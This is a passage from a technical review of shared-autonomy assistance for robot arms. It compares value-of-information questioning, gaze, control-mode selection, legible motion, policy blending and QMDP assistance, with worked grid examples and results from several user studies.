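The *value of information* is how much an answer lowers the expected cost, without counting the cost of obtaining that answer. Here it is 4 − 2.48 = 1.52 steps, so asking is worthwhile if the delay and annoyance together add less than that to the cost.

QMDP estimates the expected cost of asking the question as 1 + 2 = 3, the same as waiting or moving to either side, so asking has no benefit under this estimate.

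An answer is useful only if it could change what the robot does. Let *p* be the probability of the more likely cup. If *p* is below 0.881, the answer saves 4 × (0.881 − *p*) steps on average. Above that, it saves nothing, because even a press toward the other cup would leave that cup less likely. A question that takes one step is therefore worth asking only if *p* is below 0.63.

Many systems choose questions by *expected information gain*, the average fall in the entropy of the belief. The table compares the two measures for a left-or-right press at (0, 4).

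| Probability of likelier cup | Value of the answer | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.52 steps | 0.47 bits |
| 0.7 | 0.72 steps | 0.41 bits |
| 0.9 | 0 steps | 0.19 bits |

At 0.9, a robot that maximizes information gain would still rate the question as informative, although the answer cannot affect its choice. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes REVOIR, a method that uses the value of information instead and is designed for assistants based on large language models. It simulates how much better the assistant would do after an answer, subtracts a penalty for asking, and compares the result with acting at once. On ambiguous questions and household planning tasks, REVOIR succeeded more often and asked fewer questions than several alternatives, including one based on expected information gain. The tests did not involve a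 robot arm.

An answer is also more useful when a mistake would waste more time. If two cups are 10 cm apart and the gripper moves at 10 cm per second, going to the wrong cup first adds about a second. An answer that is correct 88% of the time then saves 0.38 seconds on average, which is too little to justify a prompt. If the arm also closes on the wrong cup and needs 10 seconds to let go and back out, the same answer saves 4.2 seconds on average.

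The robot usually doesn't need to ask right away. If the operator is silent, a robot that asks at the starting cell needs 1 + 6 + 0.48 = 7.48 steps. A robot that first drives forward to (0, 4) and asks there also needs 4 + 3.48 = 7.48 steps. If the operator pushes left or right on the way, the robot may not need to ask at all.

### Evidence that arrives without asking

An operator who pushes every turn gives the robot the same evidence as the question, without the extra step. Aronson and Admoni (2022), in *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation*, prove a general result of this kind for an operator who follows the maximum-entropy model. They measure *regret*, the extra cost of the robot's action compared with the best action for the true goal. For two goals and |*A*| possible actions, they show that

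expected regret ≤ *R*max / (1 + exp(*R*min) / (|*A*| − 1)),

where *R*min and *R*max are the regrets of the least and most costly mistakes. The bound applies once mistakes are costly enough that the robot takes the best action whenever the operator's input points to it. Regret then comes only from the operator's wrong inputs, which become exponentially rarer as their cost rises.

At (0, 4), with left and right as the only actions, a wrong step always adds 2 to the cost, and the bound is 2 / (1 + *e*²) = 0.24 steps. If each step had a cost of 3 instead of 1, the bound would be 6 / (1 + *e*⁶) = 0.015. So if people make fewer mistakes when mistakes add more to the cost, the operator's input is most reliable where the robot most needs it. This assumption may hold for mistakes caused by carelessness, but not for those caused by a tremor, which doesn't weaken when the drink is hot.

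Questions also annoy people who want to get on with a task. Javdani and colleagues argued that making users state their goals leads to ineffective collaboration, and that the robot should use implicit evidence instead. Casper's users had a related complaint, that it kept interrupting them with wrong guesses.

Aronson and Admoni show that the argument for relying on the operator's steering is weaker when the interface is limited. Their proof requires that the operator can give any input the robot could use. With control modes, the operator's best available input may be a forward push that fits both cups, so the robot can't tell which cup the operator wants even though the operator has made no mistake. If it knew, it could already be turning the wrist to prepare for that cup.

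Devices for people with severe impairments make this worse. The head array in Gopinath and Argall's 2020 study has three switches in a headrest. One cycles through seven control modes, and the other two move the arm back and forth along the selected axis. A sip-and-puff device also controls one axis at a time. Such inputs are sparse, and many are consistent with several goals.

Gaze can provide some of the missing information about the user's goal without the robot having to ask. Aronson and Admoni had 12 people pick up one of two cups with a robot arm, which they controlled from home over a video link. The cups' handles pointed in different directions, so the correct wrist angle depended on the goal. Participants usually began with movements that suited both cups. In the 47 trials where the software combined gaze with joystick input, gaze indicated a goal within 20 seconds in 21 trials,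 later in 9, and never in 17.

The trials with an early indication were significantly shorter than those with joystick input alone, and participants steered for less of the time. People who look at a cup early may also steer more decisively, so gaze may not account for the whole difference. Across all trials, adding gaze to joystick input did not significantly reduce trial length, and using gaze alone increased it. Still, eight of the 12 participants never noticed that the robot responded to their gaze, so using gaze is much less intrusive than a prompt.

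### Choosing the operator's control mode

The robot can also change which inputs are available. Gopinath and Argall (2017), in *Mode Switch Assistance To Maximize Human Intent Disambiguation*, proposed selecting the control mode in which the operator's movement would best help the software tell the possible goals apart. They called this *inverse legibility*, since it reverses ordinary legible motion, in which a robot moves so that a person can recognise its goal.

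On the grid, suppose the joystick has one mode for moving forward and another for moving sideways. Forward pushes fit both cups equally well, so an operator who starts in the forward mode may give no useful evidence for four steps. In the sideways mode, the first push raises one cup's probability to 0.881. Both cups require two sideways steps and four forward steps, so starting sideways adds no distance or mode switches.

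The 2020 version of the method calculates how the belief would change if the operator pushed along each axis, in each direction. It scores the projected belief on four features:

- the largest probability, Γ
- the sum of the differences between all pairs of probabilities, Λ
- the gap between the two largest probabilities, Ω
- how fast the probabilities move apart with further motion, Υ.

The score for one direction is

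*D* = *w* Γ Λ Ω + (1 − *w*) Υ,

with *w* = 0.5. The software adds up the scores for both directions of every axis in a mode and selects the mode with the highest total. On the grid, a sideways push gives Γ Λ Ω = 0.881 × 0.762 × 0.762 = 0.51, while a forward push gives 0.5 × 0 × 0 = 0.

This score measures how much the robot would learn from a push, but not how likely the operator is to make it. It could therefore favour an axis along which the operator has no reason to move. Dropping any of the four features made the method work worse during development, so it may also need retuning for a new task.

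Gopinath and Argall tested the method with eight people, who used a joystick and the head array to control a Kinova MICO arm. In one task, participants reached for one of five objects. In the other, they poured from a cup into one of two containers and then put the cup down in one of two places. The robot blended in assistance throughout. In the manual condition, participants changed modes themselves. In the other, they could also press a button to have the software choose the mode, and had to press it at least once per trial.

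| | Manual | With mode selection |
|---|---|---|
| Successful trials | 94 of 96 (97.9%) | 148 of 160 (92.5%) |
| Robot's average share of the command | 25% | 27% |

With the head array, mode selection significantly reduced the number of button presses. With the joystick, participants made fewer manual mode switches, but the presses needed to request a mode offset this reduction. Completion times did not differ significantly with either interface. The difference in success and the small rise in the robot's share could both be due to chance.

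Some of the saving with the head array may not come from inferring the goal. Jumping straight to another mode avoids cycling through the ones in between, whichever mode the software chooses. A fairer comparison would give participants the same button but have it select the mode that saves the most time.

Participants overwhelmingly preferred mode selection, but only half of them found it user-friendly. The software took 2 to 2.5 seconds to choose a mode and did not explain its choice. Participants often requested a mode and then switched out of it without steering, so the robot learned nothing from the request. Gopinath and Argall suggest calculating the modes in advance and training people to understand how their inputs help the robot.

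### Moving the arm to learn more

Changing the gripper's position can also make the operator's inputs more informative. Suppose one cup is 30 cm in front of the gripper and another is directly behind that cup, 60 cm from the gripper. Both cups lie in the same direction while the gripper approaches along the line through them. If it moves 10 cm to one side as it approaches, the directions to the cups differ by 31 degrees when it is 10 cm short of the nearer one. This detour adds about 6.5 cm to the path if the operator wants the nearer cup. If the operator wants the farther cup, the arm has to go around the nearer one anyway.

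Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Balanced Information Gathering and Goal-Oriented Actions in Shared Autonomy*, built a system that balances moving toward the goal it has inferred against moving to states where the operator's input reveals more about the goal. They tested it with people who were doing another task at the same time, when input is likely to be sparse. Both this system and conventional goal-directed assistance identified the goal and finished the task significantly faster than unassisted control. Brooks and Szafir report trade-offs between the two kinds of assistance, so the result supports shared autonomy more clearly than it supports information gathering.

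Gopinath, Thompson and Argall (2022), in *Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control*, choose both the position and the control mode. Their measure is the *mutual information* between the operator's next input and the goal, which is the expected information gain from that input:

*I*(*s*) = Σ *b*(*g*) Σ *p*(*u* | *s*, *g*) log₂ [*p*(*u* | *s*, *g*) / *p*(*u* | *s*)].

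The first sum runs over goals and the second over inputs. In this formula:

- *s* is the gripper's position together with the active control mode.
- *b*(*g*) is the current probability of goal *g*, so likelier goals count for more.
- *p*(*u* | *s*, *g*) is the probability of receiving input *u* from someone who wants *g*.
- *p*(*u* | *s*) is the same probability averaged over all the goals, weighted by the belief.
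- The ratio compares the two. It is above 1 if the input is evidence for *g*, below 1 if it is evidence against *g*, and exactly 1 if the input is uninformative. The logarithm is then zero.

For an even belief and a choice between pressing left and right at the start of the grid, the inner sum is the same for both cups:

0.881 × log₂(0.881 / 0.5) + 0.119 × log₂(0.119 / 0.5) = 0.47 bits.

The table shows how the result depends on the position and the available inputs.

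| Gripper | Available inputs | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Forward only | 0 bits |
| (0, 0) | Forward, left, right | 0.25 bits |
| (0, 0) | Left, right | 0.47 bits |
| (0, 4) | Forward, left, right | 0.42 bits |

The formula weights each input by its probability, which the earlier mode-selection score did not do. Gopinath and colleagues also include mode switches among the inputs, so the calculation accounts for the possibility that the operator immediately leaves the mode the robot chose. To model a sip-and-puff device, they measured how often each participant chose the correct breath for a command and how often the device registered it correctly. An error-prone device lowers the mutual information.

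The robot looks for the state with the highest value of

*I*(*s*) − *c* Σ *b*(*g*) × distance from *s* to *g*,

where *c* is a weight that the designer chooses. The second term favours states near the probable goals, and breaks ties when several states are equally informative. It does not measure whether the information is worth having. On the grid, the sideways mode scores 0.47 bits at the start even if the robot could drive forward for four steps without needing an answer.

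Gopinath and colleagues had the operator and the robot take turns. The operator steered first, with blended assistance, and handed over control by giving no input for about two seconds. If the belief's entropy was above a threshold, the robot moved to the most informative state within one grid cell of its position, changed the mode, or did both. Otherwise, it moved toward the most likely goal. The operator could not interrupt the robot's turn.

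Nine people tested this on a screen, using a sip-and-puff device to move and rotate a simulated robot toward one of three or four goals. In the control condition, the robot used its turns to move a random distance toward the most likely goal. Over 432 trials, participants using the information-gathering version made significantly fewer mode switches, took fewer turns, spent a smaller share of the time steering, and finished significantly sooner. Success rates were similar, at 93.1% and 90.2%.

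The shorter completion times are better evidence for the method than the fall in mode switches, because the study counted only the participant's switches, and the robot could now make some of them. The control condition was also a weak baseline, because its robot headed for the most likely goal. A robot that planned over all the goals would often have found a movement that helped with several of them. Neither this study nor the 2020 one compared information gathering with such a planner, so they do not show how much QMDP loses by leaving out information gathering.

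Participants did not report a significantly lower workload. They rated the information-gathering robot higher for working out their goal quickly, but the control robot higher for helping them move toward it. This is understandable because some of the first robot's movements were meant to gather information.

### Asking in words or with a menu

A robot that asks openly has to decide when to interrupt. The system in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) asks when

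*H*(*g*) > *C*(*t*) log *n*,

where *H*(*g*) is the entropy of the belief, *n* is the number of goals, and *C*(*t*) is the cost of interrupting. This cost is highest just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum, which prevents a burst of questions. The system then chooses the question whose possible answers would leave the least uncertainty on average.

Dividing both sides by log *n* shows that the rule is a threshold on normalised entropy. If the robot believes all the goals are equally likely, it would therefore ask at the starting cell of the grid whenever *C*(*t*) is below 1. The rule does not account for how long the robot could usefully continue without an answer. A builder could add a condition so that the robot asks only when the likely goals require different next actions.

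The kind of help the robot asks for also matters. *REALM* (2025) estimates how much different forms of human help, including no help, a choice from a short menu, and a period of direct control, would reduce the robot's uncertainty about what to do. It penalises each for the amount of input it requires. Picking from a menu takes one input while direct control takes many, so a menu can be the better option even if it resolves less of the uncertainty. The penalty should be large for someone using a sip-and-puff device.

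Designers also need a way to judge whether a system asks too much. *PACT* (2026) proposes

utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per step).

Suppose a robot gives the correct assistance on 80% of steps without asking questions. If it asks a question every fifth step, its accuracy has to rise above 96% to improve the score. If it asks more often than every fourth step, even perfect accuracy is not enough. The formula penalizes excessive questions, but it counts all mistakes equally. A question before the robot pours hot tea can be worth asking even if it lowers the score.

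Robots can also learn when to interrupt an operator. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes a robot that explores on its own and alerts an operator when it needs help, for example because of debris in a tunnel. Its decision depends on the surroundings, how well it can cope alone, and how useful the operator's help is likely to be. In simulation and a study with a physical robot, it made more progress per alert and reduced the operator's workload compared with a robot that used a fixed threshold.

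Asking is more useful for the tunnel robot than for a wheelchair-mounted arm. The tunnel robot works alone between alerts, so without an alert it gets no help. Someone steering an arm is already supplying evidence about the goal, so a question is useful only if it would reveal more than their next few inputs.

### Showing the inferred goal

Instead of asking, the robot can show the operator which goal it has inferred. The operator can then correct a wrong guess or let go if the guess is right. In the study of legible motion by Liu and colleagues, the robot does this through its movement. They score a possible robot action *a* by

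log *p*(*a* | *x*, *g*\*) − log [highest *p*(*a* | *x*, *g*) for any other goal],

where *g*\* is the likeliest goal. The probabilities come from the operator model, so an action scores well if a person who wanted *g*\* would be much likelier to make it than a person who wanted anything else. The robot adds this score, multiplied by a weight, to a measure of progress toward *g*\*.

On the grid, suppose the gripper is at the start and the left cup has a probability of 0.881. A forward step has a legibility of zero because it is equally probable for both cups. A step to the left has a legibility of log(0.468 / 0.063) = 2. Both steps lie on shortest routes to the left cup, so a robot that plans only for the most likely goal can make the legible move without lengthening its planned route. For a robot that plans over both cups, showing the inference this way adds about a quarter of a step to the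 expected route.

Liu and colleagues tested legible assistance with 20 people in a two-dimensional simulation and 15 people using a six-axis arm. Compared with standard shared autonomy, participants understood significantly better which goal the robot had inferred, and they put less effort into steering. The robot's share of the command increases as the gripper nears the inferred goal. Unless the operator lets go of the controls, the robot's contribution is therefore hardest to see early in the approach, when a clear signal would be most useful.

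When the operator lets go, the robot takes full control. This suits an operator who has recognised the correct goal and is happy for the robot to finish. But an operator may also let go to rest or change modes, and the robot would then carry on toward a goal the operator never approved.

A display can show the robot's inference about the goal without changing the arm's path. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024), participants steered a robot toward one of several objects and decided how much input it needed. They gave significantly less input when a screen showed the robot's probability for each goal. However, a screen divides users' attention between the display and the arm, which Liu and colleagues give as a reason to communicate through motion.

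Brooks and Szafir (2020), in *Visualization of Intended Assistance for Acceptance of Shared Control*, put the display in the scene. Their 27 participants wore augmented-reality headsets while steering a robot to grasp four objects. One group saw no extra images, another saw a sphere around the inferred goal, and the third also saw images of the gripper along its planned path. The group shown both the goal and the path let the robot move without their input for a significantly larger share of the time than the group with no images, and found the robot more predictable. Showing only the goal did not significantly improve predictability, and neither display significantly changed usability ratings.

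### Surprise and loss of control

Showing the operator the robot's path also matters when the robot moves to learn the goal, because such a movement may not look like help. Brooks and Szafir give the example of an arm that briefly moves away from the object to get around a joint limit. The operator may take this as a sign that the robot has inferred the wrong goal. A detour to a more informative position could cause the same confusion, and the operator's attempt to correct it would give the software misleading evidence.

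A small movement can also replace a question. Suppose the robot at (0, 4) steps left without asking, and the operator, who has been silent, pushes right if that is the wrong way. If the operator reacts correctly 88.1% of the time, the expected total is 3.48 steps, the same as for the prompt. The robot wastes no time when its guess is correct, but half the time it first moves away from the cup the operator wants.

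A designer therefore cannot choose between the prompt and the tentative movement by counting steps. The prompt interrupts the operator, and the movement may startle them. The movement also works only if the operator is watching and can react in time. The software must also treat a lack of response to the movement as evidence, which the standard operator model does not do.

Collier and colleagues found that people felt less in control when the arm moved at a large angle to their command. This is a reason to prefer methods that don't move the arm, such as suggesting a control mode, and to let the operator decide when to use them. The turn-taking system of Gopinath and colleagues takes more control from the operator, who has to wait until the robot finishes its move. They kept the robot's moves small so that each would feel like a nudge, although larger moves might have saved more effort.

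When someone steers continuously with a joystick, moving only to gather information probably helps too little to be worthwhile. The robot can still choose the more informative of two equally good actions. With a head array or sip-and-puff device, a better first step is to start in a control mode that separates the goals, particularly if the operator will need that mode anyway. Asking the operator is most useful just before an action that is hard to undo, when the probable goals still call for different actions and the operator has stopped giving input.

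## Testing against predict-then-blend assistance

Helping toward several goals at once should get the arm to the right one sooner, but people may not like the help or make good use of it. To test this, Javdani and colleagues ran three user studies comparing QMDP assistance with a robot that acted on a single predicted goal.

### The blending baseline

In the grasping and feeding studies, the competing system was a version of Dragan and Srinivasa's policy blending. It calculates its confidence as

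conf = max(0, 1 − *d*/*D*),

where *d* is the distance from the gripper to the nearest target, and *D* is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. The confidence sets the robot's share of the mix. If the share simply equals the confidence, the arm carries out

(1 − conf) × *u* + conf × *a*,

where *u* is the operator's command and *a* is the robot's command for the most probable goal. With *D* = 40 cm, an operator who starts 60 cm from a cup gets no help for the first 20 cm. The robot's share is 25% at 30 cm and 75% at 10 cm.

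This confidence does not depend on the goal probabilities. With only one cup on the table, the robot would have no goal to infer, but it would still wait to help until the gripper was within 40 cm. If the operator steers close past one cup to reach another, the robot strongly assists movement toward whichever cup the software currently ranks first. A comparison with this baseline therefore tests two differences at once: whether the robot plans for all the goals, and whether it helps from far away.

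### When two good commands make a bad one

Blending can also go wrong because the software combines two commands without evaluating the result. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, analyses this problem for a general weighted mix,

*K*ₕ*u* + *K*ᵣ*a*, with *K*ₕ + *K*ᵣ = 1.

Suppose a jug stands between the gripper and a cup. The operator steers to pass 10 cm to the left of the jug's centre, while the robot's planned route passes 10 cm to the right. Both routes are safe, but an equal mix of the two drives the gripper into the jug. A mix weighted heavily toward the robot overrides the operator's good choice, and one weighted heavily toward the operator gives them almost no help.

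Trautman's alternative keeps several possible robot routes and favours those that agree with the operator. In a simplified form, each route gets the score

(planner's weight) × exp(−(distance from the operator's route)² / 2*s*),

where *s* sets how much disagreement the system tolerates. Suppose the planner gives the right-hand route a weight of 0.6 and the left-hand route 0.4, and *s* is 50 cm². The routes are 20 cm apart, so the right-hand route scores 0.6 × *e*⁻⁴ = 0.011. The left-hand route scores 0.4, about 36 times as much, and the robot helps the operator pass on the left.

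Trautman proves that linear blending gives the best compromise between agreement, safety and efficiency if the operator model and the robot's planner each have a single peak, like a bell curve. If either has several peaks, blending is generally not the best, because it keeps only the highest peak of each and the best combination may include a lower one. Trautman ran no experiments, and the proof does not show how often blending fails in practice.

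A designer could add a safeguard that rejects unsafe inputs. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, objects that the operator may have information the robot lacks. In one example, a crowd blocks a robot's way to a service elevator. The operator hears that the crowd's own elevator is arriving and steers straight ahead, but the safeguard overrides the operator and sends the robot toward the wall. The objection is weaker for an arm among stationary objects. A check on the mixed command could stop the gripper before it hit the jug, but the gripper would then be stuck in front of it.

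Javdani and colleagues cite Trautman's argument as a drawback of blending. A planner that evaluates the combined motion can avoid the problem, but their implementation would not reliably avoid it. The implementation adds a correction to the operator's command by following the slope of the expected cost, and near a jug that correction could point right while the operator pushes left. Their cost function also leaves out obstacles, so their studies do not test this argument.

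In *Assistron*, Song, Fu and colleagues (2026) used a robot with a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements and may propose quite different movements for the same scene. Participants put a grape in a drawer using direct control, linear blending, or a method that treats the joystick command as a noisy measurement of the movement the operator wants. This last method generates movements that are probable given both the model and the command. It produced significantly shorter paths than linear blending, and Song and colleagues attribute the difference to conflicts between the model's proposals and the operator's commands. Trautman described the same mechanism, but this comparison measured path length and time, not collisions.

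### Making the comparison fair

Both systems should use the same goal predictor. Otherwise, a difference in results could come from better inference rather than from how the robot used its belief. Javdani and colleagues used the same predictor for both systems in the grasping study.

The experimenter should also tune both systems. Blending starts late if *D* is small, and pulls toward wrong guesses from farther away if *D* is large. Javdani and colleagues describe *D* as "some threshold past which confidence is zero" and do not give its value, so their results may not hold for well-tuned blending. Anyone repeating the comparison could choose *D* in a pilot study with other participants, and tune the strength of the QMDP assistance in the same way.

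In the grasping study, each participant used both blending and QMDP assistance, so differences in skill between people could not favour either system. People get better at steering with practice, which favours whichever system they use second, so half the participants started with blending and half with QMDP assistance.

Direct control is worth including as a further condition because both kinds of assistance could be worse than none. The feeding study included it, but the grasping study did not.

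Participants should not know which system the experimenters favour. Javdani and colleagues called the systems "method1" and "method2" and did not explain either. But the difference was obvious after the first trial, because QMDP assistance starts moving the arm at once and blending does not.

None of the three studies separated the effect of planning for all the goals from the effect of helping early. That would take two more conditions, one in which the robot helps toward the most likely goal from the start, and one in which it averages over all the goals but waits to help until it is confident about the user's goal.

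### Grasping three objects

Ten people took part in the grasping study, nine men and one woman. All had experience in robotics, but none had used the system before. They steered with two joysticks, one for the horizontal plane and one for height, so they did not have to switch control modes. They relied on the assistance for the small amount of wrist rotation the task required.

Each participant practised without assistance, then practised grasping a canteen, a block and a cup once with each system. In the recorded trials, they grasped each object once more with each system. If a grasp failed, the participant repeated the trial and the failure didn't count, so the study measured speed but not reliability. Only two grasps failed with each system.

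Participants finished significantly faster with QMDP assistance (*F*(1, 9) = 12.98, *p* = 0.006) and used significantly less joystick input (*F*(1, 9) = 7.76, *p* = 0.021). *F* compares the difference between the systems with the unexplained variation. The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the systems were equal, and by convention a result is significant if *p* is below 0.05.

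QMDP assistance saved the most time on the trials that took longest with blending. This could mean that it helps most when steering is hard, but some of the pattern comes from the choice of axes. Javdani and colleagues plotted the blending time minus the QMDP time against the blending time, so a blending trial that was slow by chance increases both values.

Participants knew they were faster with QMDP assistance, but they felt significantly more in control with blending (*p* = 0.007). One said of the QMDP system, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of its own". The systems differed less on whether the robot did what participants wanted, so some participants apparently got the movement they wanted without feeling in control of it.

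Participants rated their agreement that they would like to use each system on a seven-point scale, averaging 4.9 for blending and 4.1 for QMDP assistance. When asked to choose between the two on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (QMDP assistance), with 4 as neutral, they averaged 2.9. Neither result was statistically significant. If the ratings are treated as ordinary measurements, the 95% confidence interval for the average choice is about 1.6 to 4.2, which is compatible with anything from a strong preference for blending to no preference.

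### Spearing a bite of food

Eating by oneself is among the most important uses for an assistive arm. For the feeding study, Javdani and colleagues recruited 23 able-bodied people aged 19 to 59 from the local community. Participants used a two-axis joystick with three control modes to position a Kinova MICO arm's fork above one of three bites of food. The robot then speared and served the bite automatically. The researchers measured only the positioning step.

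Each participant did five trials with each of four methods: direct control, blending, QMDP assistance and full autonomy. With the first three, participants said aloud which bite they wanted so the researchers could check whether they got it. Under full autonomy, the robot chose the bite.

The researchers excluded one participant who did not understand the instructions. Another could not use blending because one of the robot's fingers had broken, so the researchers left out that person's blending data and final ranking. Two others each missed one trial. The table compares the methods, with *p*-values corrected for the number of comparisons.

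| Measure | QMDP against blending | QMDP against direct control | Blending against direct control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Higher (*p* = 0.0498) | Higher (*p* = 0.021) | Not significant |
| Time | Shorter (*p* < 0.001) | Shorter (*p* < 0.001) | Not significant |
| Mode switches | Fewer (*p* < 0.001) | Fewer (*p* < 0.001) | Not significant |
| Joystick input | Less (*p* < 0.001) | Less (*p* < 0.001) | Less (*p* < 0.05) |
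| Feeling of control | Lower (*p* < 0.001) | Lower (*p* = 0.008) | Lower (*p* = 0.002) |
| Ranking | Better (*p* = 0.006) | Not significant | Not significant |

Participants clearly needed less time and effort with QMDP assistance than with blending, but the difference in success rate was only just statistically significant. Eight of the 22 participants never switched modes with QMDP assistance.

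Blending gave no help for 69% of the time. Its help began after 29.4 seconds on average, whereas participants with QMDP assistance finished the whole positioning step in 18.5 seconds. If blending kept helping once it had started, its trials would have lasted about 43 seconds.

Participants ranked QMDP assistance above blending, but not significantly above direct control. On average, they ranked direct control above both blending and full autonomy, but these differences weren't significant either. Without the direct-control condition, the result would have looked like a general preference for more assistance.

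Full autonomy was the fastest method, but many participants disliked that they couldn't choose their bite. One complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted." QMDP assistance had a slightly higher success rate than full autonomy. The difference was not statistically significant, but it may be real, because some participants corrected small errors in the detected position of the food.

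### Wrapping gifts beside a robot

In the gift-wrapping study, the person tied ribbons around four boxes while a two-armed robot called HERB stamped them. Each controlled their own movements, so there were no commands to blend. The competing predict-then-act system waited until one box had a 50% probability of being the person's goal, then stamped a different box. A third system stamped the boxes in a fixed random order.

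Javdani and colleagues recruited 28 people, who each used all three systems in a counterbalanced order. They excluded two for not following directions and left five more out of the distance measurements because the camera had tracked them badly. They counted a collision whenever the robot's hand came within 8 cm of the person's.

| | QMDP | Predict-then-act | Fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a collision, out of 26 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
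| Robot's working time | 64.6 s | 56.7 s | 46.4 s |
| Total time | 65.9 s | 60.6 s | 58.6 s |
| Average rating without a collision, out of 7 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Average rating with a collision, out of 7 | – | 4.9 | 4.4 |

Participants spent 0.44% of the time in collision with the predict-then-act robot and none with the QMDP robot, a significant difference (*p* = 0.027). However, the predict-then-act robot stopped monitoring the person once it had chosen a box. A version that kept monitoring and changed its plan might have avoided these collisions, so the result is clearer evidence for continuous monitoring than for planning over all the goals.

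People waited for the robot for 0.46 seconds on average with QMDP and 1.62 seconds with the fixed order (*p* = 0.048). A 2016 conference paper on the study, *Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization* by Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues, lists less idling as an advantage over predict-then-act as well, but in the later analysis only the difference from the fixed order was significant. Either way, people saved about a second in a task that takes a minute.

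The QMDP robot took significantly longer in total than either alternative. Some of the delay probably came from how it moved, because the other two systems used a separate, more optimised motion planner. A fairer test would have all three move equally fast. This could also change the collision result, since a slower robot gives people more time to keep out of its way.

Ratings depended significantly on whether a collision occurred (*p* = 0.018), but not on the system after controlling for collisions (*p* = 0.733). The absence of collisions may therefore have offset any annoyance at the slower robot.

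### Why preferences reversed

People leaned toward blending in the grasping study and preferred QMDP assistance in the feeding study. QMDP assistance reduced their feeling of control in both, so loss of control alone cannot explain the difference in preference.

Javdani and colleagues point to when the hardest part of each task came. In the grasping task, participants moved the hand close to an object, and blending then turned the hand for them. In the feeding task, they had to cycle through control modes to turn the fork downward before moving it to the food, so blending usually started helping only after they had done the hardest part. QMDP assistance could turn the fork immediately because all three bites required it to point down.

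Participants' comments support this explanation. One said of blending that "most of the hard work was done by me." The measured assistance also fits, since QMDP assistance was greatest relative to the operator's input early in the movement, while blending gave none at first.

There are other possible explanations:

- The lean toward blending in the grasping study may have been chance. A significant preference in one study and an insignificant one in the other do not establish that preferences differed between the tasks.
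- The participants were different. People with experience in robotics may steer better, or mind more when a robot acts on its own, than people recruited from the local community.
- The feeding task was harder in general. People may accept more help with any difficult task, whether the hard part comes first or last.
- The feeding study included direct control and full autonomy. After trying both extremes, participants may have seen QMDP assistance as a reasonable compromise.

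Practice is a less likely explanation. Some participants in the grasping study said they might come to prefer QMDP assistance with more experience, but they had already grasped at least six objects with it, including practice. Participants in the feeding study did only five trials with it.

The timing explanation seems the most plausible because it accounts for both the comments and the large difference in mode switches. But it remains a guess until someone varies only the timing. An experimenter could start some feeding trials with the fork already pointing down. If Javdani and colleagues are right, the preference for QMDP assistance over blending should shrink or disappear in those trials.

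The feeding task also suited QMDP unusually well. A blending system with an extra rule to point the fork down first would have removed much of the early work without inferring anything. If the bites had needed different fork angles, QMDP assistance could have done less at the start.

### A controller weighted by entropy

The baseline in the Javdani studies based its confidence on distance, but a blending system can use the belief instead. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (October 2026) uses the normalised entropy of the belief, *Ĥ* (0 for certainty, 1 for an even belief). Model predictive control plans a few steps ahead, carries out the start of the plan and then plans again. For the gripper's position *p*, the controller minimises

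*Ĥ* |*p* − *p*ₕ|² + (1 − *Ĥ*) Σ *b*(*g*) |*p* − *g*|²,

where *p*ₕ is the position the operator has commanded. If no speed limit or obstacle interferes, setting the derivative to zero gives

*p* = *Ĥ* *p*ₕ + (1 − *Ĥ*) *m*,

where *m* is the average position of the goals, weighted by probability. The controller is therefore another linear blend, with an average over all the goals in place of the single likeliest one.

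When the gripper is in front of the two cups and the robot considers them equally likely goals, *Ĥ* is 1 and the robot gives no help, even though both cups are straight ahead. Other confidence-based blending systems also withhold help in this case. After a push to the left raises the left cup's probability to 0.881, *Ĥ* falls to 0.53 and the robot's weight rises to 0.47.

Entropy can also make the robot help too much. Suppose two of six possible goals each have a probability of 0.5. *Ĥ* is then only 0.39, so the robot's weight is 0.61 and it pulls toward the point midway between the two objects.

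In the user study, 20 people watched a screen and steered a robot arm with a game controller to pick three items from a container in a fixed order. There were six possible goals. Each participant did two trials with each of three controllers, in random order. The two comparison controllers based their assistance on distance. A-MPC weighted several targets by how close they were. B-MPC left the operator in control until the gripper was near a target that had been given to the software in advance.

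| | Entropy-weighted | B-MPC | A-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item | 4.40 s | 11.22 s | 24.70 s |
| Path length | 0.47 m | 0.84 m | 2.37 m |
| Joystick input (summed over time) | 19.7 | 49.8 | 108.1 |
| Feeling of control, out of 7 | 5.65 | 5.80 | 3.10 |

The entropy-weighted controller took 61% less time than B-MPC and 82% less than A-MPC. Its ratings did not differ significantly from those of B-MPC on any question. Unlike in the Javdani studies, participants did not report feeling significantly less in control with the faster controller.

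B-MPC was slower even though it knew the target from the start, which shows how much time a robot can lose by waiting to help until the gripper is close to the target. But the comparison may understate B-MPC's performance. The researchers used the published settings for B-MPC, but tuned A-MPC for their own robot because A-MPC's settings were not available.

The entropy-weighted controller also used the operator's gaze as evidence. The controller reached 90% confidence in a goal after an average of 2.6 seconds. Participants knew which item came next and could look at it immediately, so gaze was probably very informative. The researchers have not yet tested the controller without gaze, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from gaze and how much from the entropy weighting.

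Waiting for a clear belief about the user's goal does little harm if the belief becomes clear within seconds. With a joystick alone, the same controller might wait much longer. The study included neither QMDP assistance nor direct control, so it does not show whether entropy weighting is better than planning over all the goals.

### Comparisons by other groups

No independent group appears to have repeated the grasping or feeding comparison. In *Robot Trajectron V2*, Song, Du and colleagues (2025) used hindsight optimization, together with a potential field that steers the robot away from obstacles, as a baseline in simulated navigation. They report the best agreement, safety and efficiency with their own method, which learns from recorded behaviour and keeps several possible paths open. Their study provides an outside test of hindsight optimization but does not test whether it is better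 than blending.

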